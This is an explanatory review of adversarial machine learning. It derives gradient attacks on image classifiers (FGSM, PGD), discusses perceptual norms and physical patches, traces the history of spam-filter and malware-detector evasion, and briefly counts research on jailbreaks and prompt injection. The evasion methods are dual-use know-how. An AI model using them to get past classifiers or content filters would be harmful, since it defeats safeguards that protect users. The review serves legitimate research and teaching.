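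Images probably still lead on this definition, though the evidence is indirect. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples. They searched 612,495 papers from the previous ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, of which 1,652 might propose defences. They limited the test to defences for image models, explaining that these exist in vast numbers. However, this evidence covers the whole decade, so it reveals little about the newest papers.

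A broader definition covers any hostile input to a trained model, with no limit on its size, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the good word attack on spam filters. Under this definition, attacks on language models very probably outnumber attacks on image models in current research. The August count supports this, but it is an inexact test because it includes some papers on poisoning and on stealing models. The answer could easily be different for all research since 2010, since work on image attacks began much earlier and Carlini's 13,697 entries have no published breakdown by kind of model.

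The broadest definition covers any attack on an AI system, including attacks on its training data and on the software around the model. This adds papers on both language models and image models. Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of attack on the training of language models, which they left out of their main analysis, and the August list includes several papers on tampering with the memory or add-on "skills" of agents. But the definition also adds poisoning attacks on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Eight of the 63 unclear August papers concern federated learning, and it isn't clear from their titles whether the data were images. Language models probably lead on this definition too, but the size of the lead is unknown.

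NIST's 2025 taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) divides the field into predictive AI, which assigns labels or makes forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, so it does not rank images against text. It lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for both, and adds a fourth class, misuse, for generative AI alone. Misuse means getting round the limits a developer has placed on what a model may be used for, which is the purpose of most jailbreaks.

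This division differs from the one between images and text. One August paper covers a detector for scam text messages, which is predictive even though it reads text, and another covers a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, which is generative. Counting papers by NIST's categories would show how far research has moved from classifiers to generative models, and some of that move has happened within vision.

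## What makes images mathematically convenient to attack?

Fooling an image classifier is a standard optimisation problem, of a kind that the software for training neural networks already solves. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, state it as follows:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, y its correct label and δ (delta) the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Developers train a model by reducing the loss, whereas the attacker increases it while staying within the perturbation budget and keeping every pixel between black (0) and white (1).

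Demetrio and colleagues write that this formula works well for images but is hard to extend to other kinds of input. Four properties make images fit the formula, and they largely explain the simplicity that the Belfast review noted.

Pixel values are nearly continuous. Neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file differ by 1/255 of the full range, so an attacker can calculate with decimals and round at the end, which changes each value by at most half a level. An attacker can't change text this gradually, because there is no word 1% of the way from "good" to "bad".

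An image classifier is also differentiable from its label back to its pixels, so calculus gives the effect of a small change in any pixel on the loss. Backpropagation, the usual method, works backwards through the network's layers and finds the effect of every pixel in one pass. Developers use it in training to adjust the model's weights (the numbers it learns), but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. This doesn't work on some other models. One malware detector that Demetrio and colleagues attacked uses decision trees, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly, so they had to attack it without gradients, by trying variants and keeping the ones that worked best.

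Almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image. A grid of random values looks like static, but a classifier will still label it. Each value only has to stay between 0 and 1, and software can enforce this by clipping, which resets a value of 1.02 to 1. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents an attack-building toolkit, includes clipping as an option. In a program file, by contrast, one misplaced byte will most likely corrupt the whole program, and the values in a table's columns often have to be consistent with one another.

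Finally, a small norm can stand in for "a person sees no difference". An altered photograph is an adversarial example only if its correct label stays the same. Researchers can't ask a person about every trial image, but a computer can calculate a norm instantly. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes norms as "convenient to implement and to study mathematically", which is a weaker claim than that they match human vision.

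These properties can't fully explain vision's lead, because sound shares several of them. A recording is a long list of nearly continuous values, and Demetrio and colleagues note that attackers can add norm-bounded noise to audio as they do to images. Yet audio made up a far smaller share of Adversa's collection than images did. Some of that gap may be because fewer researchers work on speech.

### The fast gradient sign method

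The panda paper by Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a very simple way of solving the attacker's problem, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is easiest to derive for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most ε. Raising an input raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers the score if its weight is negative. The best attack therefore adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total is

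shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and n is the number of inputs. The L-infinity budget limits each change separately and puts no limit on their sum. With m held fixed, the shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, and the weights have an average size of 0.001. Changing every colour value by one level, or 1/255 of its range, in whichever direction raises the score, increases the score by 0.001 × 150,528 ÷ 255, or about 0.59. If the model answers "gibbon" whenever the score is above 0, and a photograph of a panda scores −0.4, this change raises the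 score to 0.19 and changes the answer. For a table with 20 columns, the same change to each input would shift the score by only about 0.00008, given weights of the same average size.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because about half the changes would raise it and half would lower it. If all the weights had the same size, the typical shift from random noise would be about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attack's. For the same reason, training on random noise does little to defend a network. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network on one of two kinds of noise, it still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, about as many as with no defence.

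A neural network isn't linear, but a small part of a smooth function looks nearly linear, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Close to the original image, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇L(x, y)

where ∇L is the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The last term has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning therefore gives the best perturbation:

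x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, up or down, so every pixel value moves by the full ε. The attack takes one pass of backpropagation and one addition.

The method is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The method is only approximate for neural networks, but it still caused an error rate of 87.15% in a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

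### Does having more inputs make a model easier to attack?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this arithmetic that models have adversarial examples because they behave too linearly and have many inputs, a theory known as the linear explanation. Most researchers at the time thought of neural networks as highly non-linear, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). If the linear explanation is right, image models are unusually vulnerable as well as convenient to study, because they have so many inputs. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that researchers have strongly suspected since the first adversarial examples that the number of inputs matters.

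The worked example exaggerates the effect because it gives the photograph and the table the same average weight. In real networks, weights get smaller as the number of inputs, n, grows. Developers usually begin training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which stops the signal from growing or fading as it passes through the layers. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the shift then grows with √n rather than n. If the photograph's weights average 0.001, the table's would average about 0.087, and the attack would shift the table's score by about 0.007. The photograph's shift is then about 87 times the table's, compared with about 7,500 times in the original example.

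Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule only for untrained networks, so they tested it on trained ones. They enlarged small photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. The larger pictures contained no new information, and the networks were equally accurate at every size. The gradients still grew with the square root of the number of inputs, which made the networks for larger pictures easier to fool. Strong enough adversarial training removed this effect, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

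Tanay and Griffin (2016) make a different objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The attack shifts the score more when there are more inputs, but the score also gets larger, so the attack needs a larger shift to change the classification. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200. Their figures imply that making the classifiers misclassify 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

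This may be compatible with the experiment with enlarged photographs, although it seems to contradict it. Tanay and Griffin used fairly strong regularisation, which discourages large weights, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that image size stopped mattering under strong regularisation.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its pictures had random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The classifier learned to measure only the brightness of the right half. The only way to change its answer was to turn the black half grey and then white, which changes the correct answer too. The pictures had 10,000 pixels each, so linearity and a large number of inputs aren't enough to produce adversarial examples.

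"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" bases its explanation on the fact that realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, like a thin sheet of paper in a large room. The boundary between two classes may divide the sheet correctly but tilt so far that it runs close to the sheet's surface. A small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary while barely changing the picture.

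Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear: the space of possible images divides into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They calculated every region on the straight line between the two and found many, usually more than in a random direction. Along that line, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. These networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable.

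FGSM can still work when the gradient changes, because the step only has to raise the loss overall. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allowed changes of 0.5% of the pixel range in their experiments and found that the size of the gradient predicted quite accurately how easy a network was to fool. Having many inputs seems to help an attacker, but it doesn't by itself explain why adversarial examples exist, and it is weak evidence that image models are more vulnerable than other kinds.

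### Projected gradient descent

If the gradient changes between the original image and the altered one, an attacker does better to take several small steps and recalculate it after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α (alpha) is the size of each step and Π stands for projection, which brings the image back within the budget. The attack climbs to a higher loss despite its name, because "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed. A typical version runs as follows:

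1. Choose a random starting image within the budget around the original.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by α, following the sign of the gradient.
4. Reset any value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and clip anything below black or above white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from other random images and keep the most damaging result.

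For example, an attack with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 might change a pixel whose original value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. If the random start is 103 and the gradient points upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109. Projection resets 109 to 108, the highest value allowed. If changes in the other pixels have reversed the gradient by then, the next step lowers this pixel to 106.

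*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) notes that the L-infinity norm makes the projection simple to calculate. Software can correct each value separately. For a program file, the equivalent step would be to find the nearest working program, which may be very hard.

PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached similar final values, although the perturbations were quite different. They concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, but they couldn't rule out a rare, far more damaging perturbation that gradients don't lead to.

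The same researchers then used PGD for adversarial training. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the resulting networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits, but only 46% accurate on small colour photographs.

### How well do norms match what people see?

A change with a small norm is usually hard to see, but norms match human perception only loosely. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that closeness under a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts, and few people would notice.

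The choice of norm also matters. Tanay and Griffin call L-infinity a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and an equal change in every pixel. Goodfellow argues for it in his 2018 slides, using handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. One picture of a 3 differs from a picture of a 7 in only 63 pixels, while adding faint noise to the 3 changes nearly all 784 pixels and leaves it a 3. The L0 norm therefore places the 7 closer to the original 3 than the noisy 3 is, and the L1 and L2 norms give similarly wrong results. Under L-infinity, the 3 and the 7 are as far apart as two pictures can be. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

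Researchers increasingly check their perturbations with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look (lower values mean more similar). *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses it to compare an attack with two harmless edits, and *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS values for three perturbation budgets.

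| Change to the picture | Average LPIPS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Saving again as a near-lossless JPEG | 0.006 | *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* |
| Attack with a budget of 8/255 | 0.067 | *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* |
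| Attack with a budget of 8/255 | 0.09 | *RAID* |
| Attack with a budget of 16/255 | 0.24 | *RAID* |
| Attack with a budget of 32/255 | 0.40 | *RAID* |

*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats two pictures as similar when their LPIPS is below 0.2 and as clearly different when it is above 0.3. By that rule, a picture changed within the common budget of 8/255 fairly safely counts as similar to the original, but one changed by 32/255 does not. At 16/255 the result depends on the picture, since *RAID* reports an average LPIPS of 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.13. LPIPS is only a substitute for asking people, and *RAID* warns that a low value doesn't prove a change is invisible.

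Even a change of 8/255 is sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports that people can see the change in a minority of pictures if they look closely. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people on spotting perturbations, which used a picture altered by 8/255 as its example of a "highly perturbed" image.

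Two attacks with the same budget can also differ greatly in how visible they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), 10 participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. The researchers told them that half the pictures were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most altered. Participants chose 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were in fact perturbed, so the percentages had to average about 50% and don't measure how often people would notice each attack in ordinary use. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only 10 participants.

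Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2017 and called better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 measures only how a model handles changes within that budget, which leaves out some changes that a person would overlook.

### Rotations, patches and printed attacks

Many changes that fool image models don't fit within a small norm. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), models hardened against L-infinity attacks still fail on pictures that are slightly rotated or shifted. Demetrio and colleagues handle such cases by replacing x + δ in the formula with a general editing function. For a rotation, δ is then the angle, and the attacker searches over one number instead of 150,528.

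*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* also lists fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects that fool image models, and says such attacks are hard even to specify mathematically. A sticker or patch is easy to see, but it covers only part of the scene and can have any colours. A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 picture, and it can change those pixels by the full range from black to white, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. The correct label doesn't change, because a person still recognises the object next to the patch.

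An attack on a physical object also has to survive being photographed. A camera may see a sticker on a road sign from different distances and angles, in sunlight or in shadow, and it adds blur and noise of its own. A perturbation as faint as the one on the panda would probably disappear in printing. The attacker therefore needs a bolder pattern that works across many views, and can look for one by solving a modified problem:

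maximise the average of L(t(x + δ), y) over many transformations t

Each t simulates one way the camera might see the object, such as from a particular angle, at a particular distance and brightness. Gradients still help if the simulation is differentiable. But a single pattern now has to work for every view, and the simulation may not match the real printer, camera or weather.

Shapira and colleagues found that digital attacks in their FRAME dataset had higher success rates than physical ones in every domain that had both. This fits the difficulties of printing and photographing, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups of attacks come from different papers with different models and goals. Some of the success rates may also be wrong, because a language model extracted them. The true gap could be larger than in the dataset, since researchers are less likely to publish a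 physical attack that failed. A physical attack, such as putting a sticker on a road sign, can still be more practical for someone who has no access to the image files.

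## How did image classifiers become the standard test case?

Image classifiers became the standard test case after 2013, when researchers at Google, Facebook and two universities found that nearly invisible changes to a picture could make the best neural networks of the time misclassify it. By then, other researchers had been attacking spam filters and malware detectors for almost ten years. Deep learning's success with images probably started the change. The ease of adjusting pixels can't fully explain it, because pixels were just as easy to adjust in 2004. Shared datasets and software helped to keep researchers working on images.

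### Spam filters and malware detectors, 2004 to 2013

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could learn to defeat another. He sent himself about 10,000 test messages padded with random words and used the results to find words that made a filter accept spam. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, judged this too much effort for a single victim but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. A month after the conference, Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, described an easier but less effective method, which was to collect uncommon words from web pages that mention the victim's email address. When he tried it on himself, his filter treated about 40% of the words as "pure ham", or strong signs of legitimate mail.

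In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest between spammers and filters into a mathematical game. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, for instance by making the advertisement harder to read, and lowers the filter's spam score by some amount. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, which they called the minimum cost camouflage:

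minimise W(x, x′), subject to C(x′) = innocent

Here x is the original message, x′ the altered one, W the total cost of the changes and C the filter's verdict. Suppose a message scores 4 points too high to get through. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 3 points at a cost of 1, adding "agenda" lowers it by 2 at a cost of 1, and misspelling "free" lowers it by 4 at a cost of 3. The lowest-cost camouflage is to add both words, for a total cost of 2. If getting the message through is worth less than that, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

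Dalvi and colleagues expected the same game in fraud detection, computer intrusion, web search and counter-terrorism. Their only example that clearly involved pictures was aerial surveillance, where people camouflage the targets.

They also assumed that the attacker knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how an attacker could learn enough by probing the filter. In their experiments for *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, an attacker without feedback had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter, while one who could send test messages needed only 30. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

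Research on evading spam filters continued, with papers in 2006, 2009 and 2010 listed on a timeline from sAIfer Lab (2025), an Italian research group. Most of these filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) write that researchers knew before 2010 that such filters were easy to evade, and that some had proposed spreading the weight more evenly across words so that a spammer would have to change more of them.

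Many researchers hoped non-linear models would be safer. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a non-linear detector for malicious PDF files, and the strongest attack they could devise got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They attributed the detector's resistance to the model's complicated internal transformation, which they thought would be hard for an attacker to reverse.

Biggio and colleagues showed later that year that an attacker didn't need to reverse it, because the gradient already gives the direction in which to change the input. They used the gradient to evade both neural networks and support vector machines (a widely used type of classifier), on malicious PDF files and on handwritten digits. They also trained substitute models on similar data and found that attacks built against the substitutes usually worked on the original classifier. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same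 method against the kind of PDF detector they had thought robust.

Unlike the attack on digits, the attack on PDF files could only add items to a file, not remove them, because removing one might stop the malware from working.

### What Szegedy and colleagues found

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were studying what neural networks learn, not security. One of their methods was to look for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. The team expected meaningful changes, such as a different background or an object with a different shape, according to Biggio and Roli, but the changes it found were almost invisible.

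They stated the search as follows:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

Here x is the picture, r the change, f the classifier and l a wrong label chosen in advance. This is too hard to solve exactly when f is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weight until they found a small change that made f assign that label. Dalvi and colleagues had set nearly the same problem for a spammer nine years earlier, with the spammer's costs in place of the distance between two pictures.

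The method worked on every picture tested. One target was AlexNet, whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition had persuaded many vision researchers to take up deep learning. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals. The average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The attack also worked on networks that read handwritten digits and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images.

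Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to a set of digits, making it about 16 times as strong as their adversarial changes. A person could hardly read the noisy digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with none of the adversarial examples.

These findings interested deep-learning researchers who had never worked on spam or malware. The best networks treated nearly identical pictures differently, which most of these researchers had assumed a good network wouldn't do. Different networks also shared some of the flaws, which is hard to explain if each network's flaws are accidental. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against one network and tested them on a smaller one, which got 20.3% of them wrong. The larger network got 6.6% wrong when tested on digits built against the smaller one. Random noise somewhat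 stronger than the adversarial changes caused no errors in either network. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the digits.

The discovery also gave researchers with no interest in attackers a reason to read about adversarial examples, because it offered a way to build better models. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into a digit network's training and got its error rate on ordinary digits below 1.2%. They reported about 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The improvement was small, and it appeared only when they also altered the signals inside the network. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training had also lowered another digit network's error rate on ordinary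 digits.

### Did the field begin in 2014?

Many papers on adversarial attacks date the field from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at a conference. Biggio and Roli call this date the field's "primary misconception" and point out that researchers had already held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same correction.

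The correction is right, since the dates of the spam papers aren't in dispute. The 2026 survey isn't strong independent support for it, because it covers much the same early papers in much the same order. It even appears to cite Biggio and Roli among the writers who accept the 2014 date, though they reject it. Biggio also has a personal interest in the correction, because the usual date leaves out his own 2013 attack. Tekeste and colleagues say that research since 2014 has been mainly in computer vision, so 2014 is a fair date for the start of the image research.

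Deep-learning researchers ignored the earlier work and ended up repeating some of it. Biggio and Roli describe them independently rediscovering substitute models and attacks that follow the gradient in several steps, both of which security researchers had already used.

Biggio and Roli describe a second misconception, that an adversarial example must be as close as possible to the original. Szegedy and colleagues were right to look for the smallest change because they wanted to measure how sensitive a network was. But an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works if a larger one is just as easy and more reliable. Later image attacks such as PGD look for the most damaging change within a budget, which is closer to what Biggio and Roli recommend. Most researchers still kept the budget small enough that people wouldn't notice the change, a condition that came from an attempt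 to understand networks.

### Datasets, software and leaderboards

Spam research had no lasting common test. Wittel and Wu complained that few collections of legitimate email were public, partly because of privacy, and that collections of spam go out of date as spammers change their methods. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 490,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, which few other researchers could have obtained.

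Results from attacks on spam filters were hard to compare. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of a single spam message, each with 400 random dictionary words added. The SpamBayes filter accepted 858 of them as legitimate, and CRM114 accepted none. Lowd and Meek found that dictionary words didn't help the spammer at all. The filters had learned from different mail, so it's unclear whether the type of filter or the mail made the difference.

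Image researchers already had public datasets that didn't go out of date, because a picture of a 7 from the 1990s still shows a 7. Three of these datasets became especially common in attack research.

| Dataset | Contents | Why attack researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels | A network trains in minutes on an ordinary computer |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels | Harder than digits but still cheap |
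| ImageNet | Over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in the version most researchers use | Closest of the three to ordinary photographs |

Researchers who wanted to attack an ImageNet classifier could download a network that another group had already trained. Many of the best-known results come from smaller datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues both used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Tanay and Griffin used MNIST. Adversa describes the research before 2019 as mostly on "toy models and datasets", but it sorted papers by type of data and didn't count how many used each dataset, so the share of the field that depends on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is uncertain.

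Free software made attacks on images easier still. CleverHans appeared in 2016, the University of Tübingen's Foolbox in 2017, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018. With any of them, a researcher could run a standard attack on an image classifier in a few lines of code. Someone attacking a malware detector still had to find a way to change a program without breaking it. The IBM toolbox later supported tabular data and audio as well, but by then image research was several years ahead.

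Competitions gave researchers a common target. At NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, Google researchers ran a contest on photographs similar to those in ImageNet. Some teams submitted attacks and others defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) explain that attackers earned points for lowering robust accuracy and defenders for keeping it high.

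Since 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench has ranked defences for image classifiers by their robust accuracy under one standard set of attacks. This addressed a problem with earlier evaluations, in which researchers had often reported high scores against weak attacks they chose themselves. Tekeste and colleagues call RobustBench a milestone in making evaluations comparable.

A leaderboard also gives researchers a reason to keep working on the same problem. They can try to beat dozens of published scores with a new defence for CIFAR-10, but may find no scores to compare with a new defence for a fraud detector. Reviewers probably reinforced the use of familiar benchmarks by asking for comparisons with earlier work, though this is an inference from how peer review normally works, and testing it would require reading the reviews.

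Evtimov and colleagues accept that common tasks and benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning but doubt the approach suits security. A benchmark fixes what the attacker can do, and real attackers adapt. They note that researchers had repeatedly broken defences with high robust accuracy when they knew how those defences worked. They welcomed a later competition, also based on images, that removed the limit on the size of the change and allowed any picture whose correct label was clear to people.

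### Are images the standard because they are easy to attack?

Researchers turned to images in large numbers only after deep networks had become the best image classifiers and Szegedy and colleagues had fooled these networks. Before then, people who studied attacks mostly chose spam and malware, because spammers and malware authors were already trying to get past the filters. Ease of attack can't explain the timing, because MNIST had been public since the 1990s and its pixels were as easy to adjust in 2004 as in 2014.

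The recent growth of research on attacking language models is also hard to explain by mathematical convenience. Words are no easier to change gradually than in 2014, yet papers on attacking chatbots went from a handful in early 2023 to hundreds a year. A large literature can therefore develop without continuous inputs and small-norm perturbations. Ease of a different kind may still matter, because anyone can type a jailbreak.

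Convenience better explains why researchers stayed with images. Attacking an image classifier was the quickest way for them to get a result. Adversa and the Belfast review both give ease of attack as a reason for the focus on images, although neither tested it against other reasons.

### Was vision simply the largest part of deep learning?

Adversa also links the number of attacks on vision to the "maturity and popularity" of vision systems. This explanation fits the timing much better. Deep networks became the main approach to image recognition from 2012, and attacks on them multiplied soon afterwards. A decade later, chatbots became the most prominent AI systems, and attack research moved towards them. In both cases, researchers seem to have turned to the models that were getting the most attention.

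Popularity would explain the size of vision's lead only if nearly two-thirds of all machine-learning research in 2018 and 2019, the years that most of Adversa's papers come from, dealt with images.

Vision's share of attack papers can't be compared directly with its share of all papers on arXiv, the server that Adversa used, because the two counts sort papers differently. On arXiv, authors choose the subject category, and someone who invents a general training method and tests it on CIFAR-10 may well choose "machine learning" over "computer vision". Adversa sorted papers by what they attacked, so it would probably count an attack tested on CIFAR-10 as vision. Suppose that out of 100 arXiv papers, authors file 35 under vision, 40 under machine learning and 25 under everything else. Vision's share of attack papers, at 65%, would then be almost double its share of papers overall. But if half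 of the 40 machine-learning papers also use images, the overall share is 55%, and most of the difference disappears. A useful comparison would have to sort both sets of papers by the data in their experiments.

Comparing vision with other fields gives a rougher test that avoids this problem. In Adversa's count, images outnumber text by about six to one and audio by about fifteen to one. If popularity were the only cause, image research overall would also have to be about six times as large as text research and fifteen times as large as audio research. Vision was the bigger field, but language research had several leading conferences of its own, so a sixfold difference seems too large. Vision's popularity probably explains a good part of its lead, but not all of it.

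### Did visible results or safety fears matter?

Adversa suggests that attacks on images are also more convincing because people can see the evidence. A reader who sees two pictures that look identical, one labelled "panda" and the other "gibbon", understands the problem at once and can check that both show a panda. A printed page can't reproduce an attack on audio. It can show altered text, but the reader can usually see what the attacker changed, which makes the model's mistake less surprising.

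However, this advantage is hard to separate from mathematical convenience. Both depend on small pixel changes being nearly invisible, so any attack that benefits from one benefits from the other. Adversa offers no evidence that visibility affected what researchers chose to work on.

It is easier to test whether fears about self-driving cars and face recognition drove the choice of target, because that explanation predicts which vision systems researchers would attack. Self-driving cars depend on object detection and security gates on face recognition, but in Adversa's count their combined share is less than a quarter of image classification's. If safety had decided the choice, it should be much larger.

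The attacks researchers usually study also differ from the ones people fear. Evtimov and colleagues studied machine-learning systems with millions of users and concluded that the most commonly studied adversarial examples are not a significant concern for such systems. Most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and they aren't limited to small changes. Evtimov and colleagues also cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found no realistic situation in which an attacker needs the change to be imperceptible.

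Safety fears may still have attracted funding, press coverage and new researchers, which could explain part of the field's growth but not its choice of test case. For example, a researcher might take up the subject because of concerns about self-driving cars, then run the experiments on CIFAR-10 because it is practical to use.

### How far did early choices reinforce themselves?

There is good evidence that early work on images led to more of it. Carlini (2018) published a reading list for newcomers that begins with the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, continues mostly with work on images, and puts "Other Domains" last. When Carlini and colleagues tested published defences in 2025, they used only image models because so many defences existed for them. Both were reasonable choices that made images slightly more standard as a test case.

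General research on robustness contributed too, since researchers often tested their methods on images. They may have chosen images because tools and published scores already existed, or simply because images were convenient, so this pattern doesn't prove that the early choices mattered.

The shared image datasets, libraries and leaderboard seem to have kept researchers on images only while vision was the most prominent part of AI. All of them were still available in 2023, but researchers moved to attacking chatbots within about three years anyway.

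Speech is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with images. Recordings share much of the mathematical convenience of images, and deep learning had succeeded with speech by 2013, as Szegedy and colleagues mention in their first sentence. Yet audio made up only 4.1% of Adversa's count, so these two advantages were evidently not enough. Speech had fewer researchers, no dataset as quick to use as MNIST, no comparable leaderboard, and results that couldn't be printed in a paper. Because speech differed from images in all these ways at once, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

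## How do attacks on text and speech models differ?

An attacker can follow the gradient to attack a speech model, much as with an image model, but has to search through separate words to attack a text model. Text attacks typically risk changing the text's meaning, while speech attacks risk failing when the altered recording is played through a loudspeaker.

### Why the image method fails on text

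A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An attacker can calculate a gradient for these numbers, just as for pixel values. But only certain lists of numbers correspond to tokens, and a small change to one of them almost always produces a list that matches no token.

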